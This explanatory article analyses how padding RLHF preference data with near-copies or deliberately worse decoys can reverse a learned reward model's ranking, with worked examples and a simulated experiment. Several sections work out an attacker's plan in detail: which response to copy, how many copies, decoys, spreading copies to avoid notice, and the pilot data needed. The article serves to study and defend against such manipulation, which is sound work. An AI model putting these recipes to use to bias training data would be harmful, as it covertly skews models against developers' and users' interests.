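# Manipulating learned rewards by adding redundant responses to preference data

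## How comparisons become a reward, and what makes a response redundant

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers fit the reward model to human comparisons of responses, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

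Annotators can compare only the responses they are shown, so the scores depend on which responses are selected as well as on the annotators' preferences. In particular, the scores can depend on how many near-copies of one answer are included. An adversary might exploit this by adding paraphrases, and a carelessly built data pipeline might add them by accident. Either could change the scores even if every annotator reports honest preferences. The candidate set is the set of responses to one prompt that annotators compare with one another, and padding means adding redundant responses to it.

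### From comparisons to a score

Suppose the prompt is "How should I start learning the piano?" and there are three responses. One recommends a teacher, one a video course, and one picking out a favourite song by ear. A hundred annotators compare each pair. Seventy prefer the teacher to the videos, 60 prefer the teacher to the song, and 60 prefer the videos to the song.

Each judgement is usually recorded as a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Some collectors ask for a ranking of several responses, then split it into pairs. The judge can also be an AI model. The survey lists UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset of AI feedback, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data in general as noisy and often dependent on language-model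 judges.

To turn the records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that response $y$ beats response $z$ a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a gap of 0.85 gives 70%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The fit then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. For a record in which an annotator chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the logistic loss is

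$$-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$$

and training lowers the sum of this loss over all records. At a gap of 0.85, a record that agrees with the scores adds 0.36 to the sum and a record that contradicts them adds 1.20.

No three scores can reproduce the piano data. For the teacher to beat the videos 70% of the time, their scores must differ by 0.85, and for the videos to beat the song 60% of the time, theirs must differ by 0.41. Together these gaps put the teacher 1.25 above the song, which implies a 78% win rate, but only 60 in 100 annotators chose the teacher over the song. The best compromise is 0.41 for the teacher, −0.14 for the videos and −0.28 for the song. More data would not help, because the annotators want different things and a single scale cannot represent that.

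In the last step the language model, which in this role bears the name "policy", generates responses and the reward model scores them. Training raises the expected score, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. With no other constraint, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$. If the starting model gave the three piano answers equally often, the trained model would recommend the teacher 48% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 91% of the time at $\beta = 5$, with the same scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally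 in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

Reward models are no longer the only source of reward in this final training. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes recipes that add rewards for answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still uses preference reward models for general behaviour in its last stage. Padding therefore matters most for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer.

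### Why the ranking follows the average win rate

The compromise in the piano example gets every win rate wrong but preserves each response's total. The fitted scores imply that the teacher beats the videos 63% of the time and the song 67%, and that the videos beat the song 53% of the time. The teacher's two figures add up to 130, as the observed 70 and 60 do. The totals for the videos (90) and the song (80) also match the observed totals.

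This holds for any data. Let $p(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count a response against itself as one half. Suppose that annotators compare all $n$ responses in the candidate set $Y$ pairwise and equally often, and that each response has a score of its own which the fit can move freely. The loss is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

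The score $r(y)$ enters through the comparisons that $y$ wins and the comparisons that it loses. Differentiating both parts and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - p(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every $y$. Adding the one-half for the self-comparison to both sides and dividing by $n$ leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in Y} \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in Y} p(y \succ z)$$

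The right-hand side is the average win rate of $y$, the mean probability that it beats a member of the candidate set. The left-hand side is the same function of the score for every response, and it strictly increases with the score. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when its average win rate is higher. In the piano example, the average win rates are 0.60, 0.47 and 0.43.

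Voting theorists call this quantity the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on every ballot, so it produces the same ordering as the average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the result into RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that when annotators disagree for reasons the data do not record, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count across annotators.

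The theorem describes an idealised fit, and each of its assumptions bears on padding.

- **All pairs, equally often.** If some responses come up more than others, the average gives them more weight as opponents.
- **Enough data.** The shares $p(y \succ z)$ must have settled. In practice a freshly generated response may appear in a single comparison, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, concede about their own theory.
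- **A free score for each response.** A real reward model is a neural network, and changing its parameters to raise one score moves others too. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a fit under such constraints can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. No free-score fit would do that.

If a response wins every comparison, its score would grow to infinity, so theorists add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order intact. In practice, many developers reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call Copeland's rule. Adding copies can change this ranking as well.

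For a trained reward model, then, the equivalence with the average win rate is a good guide to the direction of an effect but not to its size. It does show why the candidate set matters. The average is taken over the members of the set, so adding a response changes every response's average, even if it adds no new idea. Procaccia and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which adding a single copy changes the winner.

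### Clones in elections and in text

Voting theorists called redundant candidates "clones" long before language models existed. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a school election. At age 12, Tideman ran for class treasurer against Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. The two friends split their support, and Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

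Formally, a set of two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between any two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether any particular candidate outside the set wins, or whether at least one member of the set wins.

Choosing the candidate with the most first places fails this test because clones hurt each other by splitting first-place votes. Borda's rule also fails, but there a clone can help a candidate. Tideman observed that a candidate gains on the others when the ballot includes a near-copy that every voter ranks immediately below that candidate. The candidate gets an extra point on every ballot, while a rival gets one only from voters who rank the rival above both.

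Two responses to a prompt are clones in a stricter sense if every annotator values them exactly alike. Annotators then split evenly between them, so the original gains half a win from its copy, whereas Tideman's candidate gained a whole one. Against the copy, a rival gains the same win rate it has against the original, so copying a response lifts it relative to a rival only if it already beats that rival head to head. An adversary whose favoured response loses to the rival would have to copy a different response, or write a copy that is slightly but reliably worse than the original.

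Exact clones are also easy to deal with because, as Procaccia and colleagues point out, a developer can merge the data of identical responses before training. Approximate clones, such as a paraphrase or the same text with an adjective swapped for a synonym, are harder. Procaccia and colleagues define closeness by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts so that similar ones lie near each other. They assume that annotators value nearby texts almost equally. Robustness to approximate clones then means, roughly, that adding a near-copy barely changes any learned reward.

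*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that a voting rule that withstands exact clones need not withstand near ones. One of its measures of closeness is the share of voters who would have to be removed to make two candidates exact clones, and another is the average number of swaps between neighbouring places needed on each ballot. With four or more candidates, none of the three well-known clone-independent rules in the study is guaranteed to withstand near clones at any positive distance, however small, on either measure. In Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and small deliberative juries, however, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result.

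Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) extended this concern to human feedback in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They write that restaurants are seldom clones of each other but two chatbot responses may often be very similar, and that the Borda count implicit in standard RLHF "badly violates" independence of clones. Their position paper sets out a research agenda and includes no experiment on this point.

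### Repeated comparisons, new candidates and false labels

Padding is easy to mistake for two other ways of tampering with preference data, and the piano example separates them.

Someone could repeat a comparison by duplicating its record. If each teacher–video record appears ten times, that pair counts ten times as much in the loss. The fitted probability moves from 63% towards the observed 70%, and the video course's score moves towards the song's. If three scores could reproduce all the percentages exactly, the repeats would not change the fit. The repeats add no new text, and a search for identical records finds them.

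Someone could falsify a label by recording that an annotator preferred the videos when the annotator preferred the teacher, which changes the shares $p(y \succ z)$ themselves. For the videos to overtake the teacher in average win rate, they would have to change at least 21 of the 100 votes on that pair. Annotators also have a motive to misreport their own preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, because the fit behaves like an election, doing so can move the learned reward towards what the annotator wants.

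Padding adds a candidate response, such as "Find a good teacher and book a weekly lesson". Annotators compare it with the other responses and answer truthfully, so every resulting record is new and correct. Checking the labels would reveal no errors, because padding changes the set of opponents over which each response's average is calculated.

### Who could pad, and how it happens unplanned

Padding requires control over the candidate responses but not over the annotators. A data supplier may have that control. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge among the channels through which developers have recruited evaluators, and a supplier that provides the responses as well as the labels also decides how many versions of each answer to include. Contributors to an open dataset have similar control over what they upload, as does anyone who can influence the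 model that generates the candidates. These opportunities are inferred from how the data are produced. Procaccia and colleagues cite both adversarial manipulation and accidental duplication as reasons to want robustness, but they describe no attack.

The accidental route has better evidence. Developers usually obtain candidates by sampling a language model several times, and the samples tend to repeat a few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers from the whole pool. Mixing models offers limited help,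 since answers from different models still had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Two answers can be very similar without being clones, since annotators may care that one river metaphor is fine and another is trite. But the clusters show that the number of versions of an answer in a candidate set can reflect a model's habits of phrasing more than what people want.

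Zhang, Milli and colleagues note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that existing preference datasets typically draw each candidate response independently. When they sampled four responses per prompt this way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no response that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of open preference datasets, suggests that near-identical responses may weaken the training signal in one of them, HelpSteer.

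None of this measures how often accidental copies reverse a ranking, and Procaccia and colleagues say their results do not settle how common clones are in practice. Small candidate sets also limit the effect. Annotators typically see no more than four responses at a time, and a prompt with only two has no third answer to copy. Adding copies can have a large effect only if responses to the same prompt accumulate over many comparisons, or if the reward model generalizes from one prompt to similar ones.

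## Three answers and one copy: when padding changes the ranking

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust to approximate clones. Their proof relies on an example small enough to check by hand, with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three types of annotator with different tastes.

| Share of annotators | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
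| 40% | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| 30% | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| 30% | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |

Each type follows a Bradley–Terry model of its own, with a value of ln 100 for the favourite, ln 10 for the second choice and ln 1 (which is zero) for the last. Annotators with these values are consistent but not infallible. They pick their favourite over their second choice 10 times in 11, their second choice over their last 10 times in 11, and their favourite over their last 100 times in 101. The chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $b$ to $c$ is then

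$$p(b \succ c) = 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{10}{11} + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{101} + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.64$$

The other rates are calculated in the same way. A response's total is the sum of its win rates, counting the comparison with itself as one half. The fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, so they are in the same order as the totals.

| Response | Against $a$ | Against $b$ | Against $c$ | Total | Total with one copy of $c$ |
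|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| $b$ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| $c$ | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

With three responses, $a$ has the highest reward. Someone then adds an exact copy of $c$. Annotators value the copy as they value $c$, so each response's win rate against $c$ counts twice. The second count adds 0.64 for $b$ but only 0.45 for $a$, so $b$ now has the highest reward.

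The annotators' preferences are unchanged and honestly reported, and $c$ is still last after being copied. Anyone who noticed that $c$ appears twice and checked whether someone was promoting it would correctly conclude that it had gained no rank, but would miss what happened to $a$.

Procaccia and colleagues report the totals. If we solve the fit for the rewards themselves, without a penalty on large scores, $a$ scores 0.12 above $b$ before the copy is added and 0.10 below it afterwards. The gaps are small, but the policy step exponentiates them. Suppose the starting model gives the three answers equally often, counting both wordings of $c$ as one answer. At $\beta = 5$, the trained model's most frequent answer then changes from $a$ (54%) to $b$ (52%).

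### From one example to a theorem

A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ that meets two conditions. Whenever a new response is added within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one, the two must receive rewards within $\delta$ of each other, and no existing reward may change by more than $\delta$. The definition applies only to representative datasets, in which the observed win rates equal the true ones, because with fewer comparisons even a duplicate can add useful information about the original.

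The copy of $c$ is at distance zero from $c$, so it falls within every $\varepsilon$. Yet adding it shifts the gap between $a$ and $b$ by about 0.22, so at least one of their rewards moves by 0.11 or more. No $\varepsilon$ can therefore keep the change within a tolerance below 0.11. The penalty on large scores doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the order of the totals, which the copy has changed. So the standard method can fail for at least one population, though this example doesn't show how many real populations resemble it.

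Merging identical texts before training would remove an exact copy, but it would miss a paraphrase, which can also reverse the ranking. With the exact copy, $b$ leads by 0.10. A clumsy rewrite of $c$ that every annotator rejects in favour of the original two times in three would still leave $b$ ahead, with a total of 2.17 against 2.09 for $a$.

### How much each copy adds to a lead

Write $T(x)$ for the total of response $x$ over the candidate set $Y$:

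$$T(x) = \sum_{y \in Y} p(x \succ y)$$

Adding $k$ copies of a response $z$ raises $T(x)$ by $k\,p(x \succ z)$, because every response does as well against a copy as against the original. Let $t$ be the target, whose rank someone wants to raise, and $r$ the rival it has to overtake. The target's lead, $T(t) - T(r)$, therefore changes by

$$k\,\big[\,p(t \succ z) - p(r \succ z)\,\big]$$

The copies also enlarge the set, but that divides every total by the same number and cannot affect the order.

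For the reversal above, the target is $b$, the rival is $a$ and the copied response is $c$. The bracket is 0.639 − 0.451 = 0.189, and $b$ started 0.090 behind, so one copy is enough. In general, the number of copies must exceed the initial deficit divided by the bracket. If the bracket is zero or negative, adding copies will not help.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the rule for rankings of whole models, which is to copy a model that loses to the target but usually beats the rival. Under the formula, the copied response may also lose to both or beat both, as long as the target does better against it than the rival does.

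Copying the target and copying the rival have exactly the same effect on the target's lead over the rival. If $z$ is the target, the bracket becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} - p(r \succ t)$, which equals $p(t \succ r) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. If $z$ is the rival, the bracket is also $p(t \succ r) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Either copy therefore helps the target only if the target already beats the rival head to head. In that case, adding paraphrases of the rival's answer to the data hurts the rival relative to the target instead of promoting it.

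As $k$ grows, the original totals matter less. In the limit, the fit ranks responses only by how well they do against $z$, so whoever chooses which response to copy also chooses the basis for the ranking.

### Making the last answer win

Procaccia and colleagues add only one copy of $c$. The same calculation can be extended to more copies with their annotator values. The figures below use unrounded win rates.

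| Response copied | Gain of $a$ per copy | Gain of $b$ per copy | Gain of $c$ per copy | Effect on first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 | $c$ takes it after four copies |
| $b$ | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 | $a$ keeps it |
| $c$ | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.50 | $b$ takes it after one copy |

The attacker cannot make $c$ win by adding copies of $c$, no matter how many. Each copy brings $c$ 0.05 closer to $a$, and with four copies $c$ overtakes $a$. But each copy also puts $b$ another 0.14 ahead of $c$, because $b$ beats $c$ head to head.

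Adding copies of $a$ can move $c$ from last place to first. Annotators prefer $c$ to $a$ 55% of the time, so each copy raises $c$'s total slightly more than $a$'s, while $b$, which does badly against $a$, falls behind. After three copies $a$ still leads, but after four $c$ has the highest reward, with totals of 3.61 for $c$, 3.59 for $a$ and 2.94 for $b$. Adding two copies of $a$ and two of $c$ also puts $c$ first, but narrowly, with totals of 3.51 for $c$, 3.50 for $b$ and 3.49 for $a$. An attacker who feared that five near-identical answers would attract attention could spread the copies this way.

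Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, found the same pattern for Borda's rule in ordinary elections. They asked when a campaign manager who can clone only their own candidate is certain to succeed, however voters order the clones. With an even number of voters, the candidate must win head to head against every candidate currently ahead of it, and the number of clones needed to pass them must be small enough that no trailing candidate who beats it head to head overtakes it in the process. Copies of $c$ fail the first condition, because $b$ is ahead of $c$ and beats it head to head.

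An easier way to promote $c$ is to add a decoy instead of a copy. The attacker writes a plainly worse version of $c$, one that every annotator rejects in favour of $c$ 10 times in 11. This decoy adds 0.91 to the score of $c$, 0.72 to that of $b$ and 0.70 to that of $a$. One decoy is enough to put $c$ first, with 2.32 against 2.29 for $a$ and 2.22 for $b$. Fleisig and colleagues describe the same manoeuvre for elections, with an added candidate who resembles the target but is slightly worse. The rewrite has to be worse than $c$, because a faithful paraphrase puts $b$ first instead. It can't be arbitrarily bad, though, because a decoy that nearly always loses to every response adds almost a full point to each and leaves the ranking unchanged.

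### Why the annotators have to disagree

Suppose instead that a single Bradley–Terry model describes everyone, with a true reward $r^*(x)$ for each response. Then $p(x \succ z) = \sigma(r^*(x) - r^*(z))$, which rises with $r^*(x)$ whatever $z$ is. If the target has a lower true reward than the rival, it is less likely than the rival to beat any response we could copy. The bracket in the formula is therefore always negative, and each copy puts the target's total further behind the rival's.

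Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach the same conclusion from the loss function. They show that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores fits every pair perfectly, these proportions don't matter. Otherwise, the fit favours accuracy on the pairs that appear most often. Padding with $c$ adds comparisons against $c$, so it shifts the fit towards getting those right.

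This argument assumes unlimited data. With few comparisons, copies can help even when everyone agrees, because each copy is another chance to score well by luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gain disappears as comparisons accumulate.

We can test how much disagreement a reversal requires by raising the largest group's share in the counterexample above 40% and splitting the rest evenly between the other two groups.

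| Share of the largest group | Copies of $c$ needed to put $b$ above $a$ |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1 |
| 60% | 4 |
| 80% | 71 |
| above 82% | impossible |

Against an 80% majority, the attack is theoretically possible but not feasible in practice. Padding is useful for contested questions, where no answer has a large majority.

Reversals can occur without a majority cycle, although the counterexample also contains one. In it, a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, a majority prefers $b$ to $c$, and a majority prefers $c$ to $a$. Such a cycle can arise even when each annotator's preferences are consistent, and it guarantees that every response loses to some other response by majority vote.

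Strong stochastic transitivity, defined precisely in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), does rule them out. It requires that the responses have an order in which the higher of any two beats every third response at least as often as the lower one does. Under that condition the bracket can never favour the lower response, so no amount of copying moves it up. A single shared Bradley–Terry model meets the condition, as do populations whose disagreements average out into such an order.

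An equivalent test is easier to apply to data. Whenever $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, $x$'s win rate against $z$ must be at least the larger of the other two win rates. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that the two tests are equivalent. The piano example fails this one. 70% of annotators prefer the teacher to the videos and 60% prefer the videos to the song, so at least 70% should prefer the teacher to the song, but only 60% do. An attacker can exploit this by adding copies of the teacher answer. The song does better against the teacher than the videos do, 40% to 30%, so two extra copies lift the song above the videos, 2.1 to 2.0. The teacher stays first whichever answers are copied, because it does at least as well as either alternative against each of the three answers.

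First place can also change when there is no cycle. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three of four voters rank a front-runner first, a target second, a filler candidate third and an also-ran last. The fourth voter swaps the front-runner and the also-ran but keeps the other two in place. Borda's rule gives the front-runner 9 points and the target 8. Replacing the filler with three versions of itself raises the front-runner's score to 15 and the target's to 16. All four voters rank the target above the filler, but only three rank the front-runner above it, so each extra version gives the target four points and the front-runner three. The front-runner still beats every other candidate head-to-head by three votes to one.

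In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that a small increase in one response's share of the alternatives can change how others rank. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and prove that it too orders responses by a Borda count over the alternatives in the dataset. In their example, two equally common types of user disagree about two leading responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the alternatives. Raising its share to 4%, while keeping the leaders' shares equal, swaps the two leaders, even with unlimited data. If the pool held 49 versions of each leader and two of the third response, adding two more copies of the third would be enough. Ordinary data should not be expected to tip so easily, because users in this example prefer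 one leader to the other by only about 50.2% to 49.8%.

Shirali and colleagues' other example uses a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each option, then calculated which option would win on average against the rest. When the four options were equally common, the third came first. Moving a fifth of the weight among the options put a different one first. Adding one copy of a single option would move 15% of the weight, and adding two would move 25%, so padding could produce a shift of about this size, although an attacker would have to move the weight in the right direction. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers and didn't involve chatbot responses, but the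 example suggests that ordinary political disagreement can be enough for padding to change the ranking.

### Which ranking was right?

In the counterexample, there is some basis for calling the ranking without the copy the true one. Averaged over the annotators, the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2.53, 2.30 and 2.07, and these averages do not depend on which other responses are in the set. Adding one copy of $c$ moves the top reward from $a$, which has the highest average value, to $b$, which has the second highest.

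However, a developer can't use this as a check, because anonymous comparisons don't reveal the averages. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with two populations that choose between two responses. In one, everybody finds the second response twice as good as the first. In the other, half the annotators think the second response is incomparably better, while the other half find the first about twice as good. The first response wins a third of the comparisons in both populations, so the data are identical. Yet the average gap in value is modest when everybody agrees and can be arbitrarily large when the annotators are split.

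The information is missing because the records do not show who disagrees with whom, or how strongly. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. They prove that asking the same person to compare the same pair several times can recover the ranking by average value, and that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Few datasets have such repeats, and one large chatbot dataset they cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

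### What the attacker has to know

To push one target past one rival, the attacker needs only their win rates against the response to be copied and the current gap between their totals. The attacker does not need to know the types of annotator, their shares or their reasons. A small pilot can provide rough estimates. Telling the counterexample's 64% and 45% apart with reasonable confidence takes 50 or 60 comparisons of each pair. Promoting $c$ by copying $a$ is harder to plan because it requires distinguishing 55% from an even split, which takes about 400 comparisons.

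The ranking of a copy is easier to predict than that of a new response. Elkind and colleagues observe that a campaign manager who introduces a new candidate has to guess how voters will rank it, whereas a clone's position is known from the original. An attacker can likewise predict how annotators will rank a paraphrase, if they treat it like the original. The attacker would have to test decoys, because their rankings can't be predicted this way.

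The people in the pilot must also resemble the developer's annotators. If an attacker tested on an evenly divided group but 80% of the developer's annotators shared one ranking, the attacker would plan for one copy and need 71, as the table of shares shows.

A response can overtake one rival and still not win, as the failed attempt to promote $c$ by copying $c$ shows, so an attacker who wants first place has to check the effect on every response in the set. With three or four responses, the attacker can try each option on paper. With many, planning can become much harder. Elkind and colleagues prove that under Borda's rule, when some candidates cost more to clone than others, finding a set of clones that achieves the goal within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. A single prompt seldom has enough candidate responses for this difficulty to prevent an attack.

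Neither copies nor decoys can lift a target above a rival that every annotator values more, because the rival does at least as well against any third response. Similarly, Elkind and colleagues prove that in elections under Borda's rule, cloning can make a candidate win, for at least some ordering of the clones, exactly when no other candidate is unanimously preferred to it. So padding could promote an answer that only a minority likes, as long as there is no single alternative that every annotator prefers.

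All of this assumes that annotators compare the added responses with everything else as often as they compare the originals. A supplier who also chooses which pairs to show has another way to influence the ranking, since that choice changes the weights directly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average value that RLHF delivers to users with the best value achievable, and finds that the shortfall has no upper limit when the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently from the same pool.

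## The "Describe Paris" experiment: padding a trained reward model

The three-answer counterexample is a calculation about an idealised fit. In their paper's only experiment, Procaccia and colleagues got closer to practice by training small neural networks to score answers to a single request, "Describe Paris", with and without padding.

### Building the two datasets

OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the responses and simulated the annotators. The responses were short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The sample description about food mentions coq au vin and macarons, and the one about art mentions the Louvre and Montmartre. As an annotator, the model played one of three types of visitor, each with stated tastes, and chose between two descriptions.

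| Share of visitors | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

These are the tastes from the counterexample, with romance as $a$, art as $b$ and food as $c$.

For each of the 1,000 comparisons in the original dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random and had the model write a new description for each. They then drew a type of visitor according to the shares in the table and recorded that visitor's choice. The same topic could be drawn twice, so about a third of the comparisons were between two descriptions of the same topic.

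The padded dataset also has 1,000 comparisons, but the researchers drew them from four topics: food, art, romance and "restaurants". The visitors' instructions did not change and never mentioned restaurants, so the model had to infer that a visitor who likes food would like a description of restaurants. This makes "restaurants" a near-copy of food.

The researchers then turned each description into an embedding with another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small. They reduced each embedding to 1,500 numbers with principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its main directions of variation. A two-layer network with a hidden size of 32 mapped these numbers to a reward. The researchers trained it for 500 steps of 512 comparisons each, using every comparison about 250 times. The reported rewards are averages over 20 training runs.

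### The top topic changes

Procaccia and colleagues scored the descriptions and averaged the rewards by topic. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset and art had the highest on the padded one.

They also trained networks with the weighted MLE, their modified fit that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions of the answer space. The average reward of each topic was then roughly the same on both datasets. The weighted fit depends on what counts as a possible answer, so they repeated it with a narrower definition. Romance came first on both datasets.

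The lead-change rule from the counterexample explains why extra food descriptions help art, which does better against food than romance does. Two types of visitor, making up 70% of the total, prefer art to food, but only the 40% who like romance best prefer romance to food. If the simulated visitors always followed their stated tastes, the totals on the original dataset would be 1.6 for romance, 1.5 for art and 1.4 for food. A copy of food adds 0.7 to art's total and only 0.4 to romance's, which puts art ahead, 2.2 to 2.0. Food gets 0.5 from its own copy and stays last with 1.9.

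A supplier who padded the data with food descriptions to please the visitors who like food best would make the result worse for them. Romance is their second choice, and they are "very uninterested in" art, their last. The added descriptions move the top reward from romance to art.

### A change in the mix of topics

The model wrote a new text for every comparison, so the original dataset already contained hundreds of descriptions of food. Adding "restaurants" raised the share of descriptions about food, counting restaurants as food, from a third to a half. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an unbalanced mix of topics as much as the effect of copying. Under the same assumption about the visitors, art ties with romance once food reaches 40% of the descriptions. A pipeline that generated food descriptions slightly too often by chance could produce the same reversal without anyone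 adding a fourth topic.

Because both datasets have 1,000 comparisons, comparisons involving the new descriptions replaced some of the original ones. The expected number of direct comparisons between romance and art fell from about 220 to 125. An attacker who could only add to a finished dataset would have to outweigh those comparisons instead of removing them. By the same arithmetic, bringing art level with romance on the original dataset would take about 150 extra comparisons, half between food and art and half between food and romance. Matching the balance of the padded dataset would take about 440. These are substantial additions to a set of 1,000, but all of them could be labeled honestly.

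### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that the reversal can still occur under two departures from the theory. Each description appears in only one comparison, so no description has a reliable win rate. The network also scores all descriptions with the same parameters, so it can learn that visitors like art only from features that the embeddings of art descriptions share. Those features were evidently enough for the average win rates of whole topics to determine the order.

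Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are large enough to rule out chance in the data or the training as the only cause of the change. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but chance in the data is harder to rule out because the researchers describe only one dataset of each kind. If the visitors always followed their tastes, romance's expected lead on the original dataset would be about 1.3 times its standard error, so roughly one in ten such datasets would put art above romance without padding. The expected swing between the two datasets is a little over two standard errors. The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but several datasets of each kind would have made the evidence much stronger.

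The network was also small and easy to overfit. Its first layer alone has 48,000 weights, compared with only 1,000 labels, and the researchers scored the same descriptions they had used for training. Averaging by topic reduces the effect of individual comparisons that the network memorised, but it does not show how the network would score new descriptions.

A larger limitation is that the researchers chose the visitors' tastes. Those tastes reproduce the counterexample's majority cycle, so the experiment cannot show that real annotators disagree in this way. Human readers would also care about accuracy and style, which the visitors' instructions do not mention. One prompt and one population are not enough to estimate how often padding would change a ranking.

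"Restaurants" also duplicates a topic rather than paraphrasing a particular answer. The two food topics may not be equally valuable to everyone, since a visitor who likes romance might prefer a candlelit bistro to a street market. Procaccia and colleagues do not report how restaurants compared with food.

Paraphrases might behave differently from exact copies. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The paper's explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. If the same holds for single responses, a slightly worse paraphrase would lose to its original more often than their scores imply, making it less like an exact copy and more like a decoy.

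The experiment also has no adversary. The researchers knew every visitor's tastes, could choose a suitable topic to copy, and had no filter to evade. They also did not train a language model on the resulting reward.

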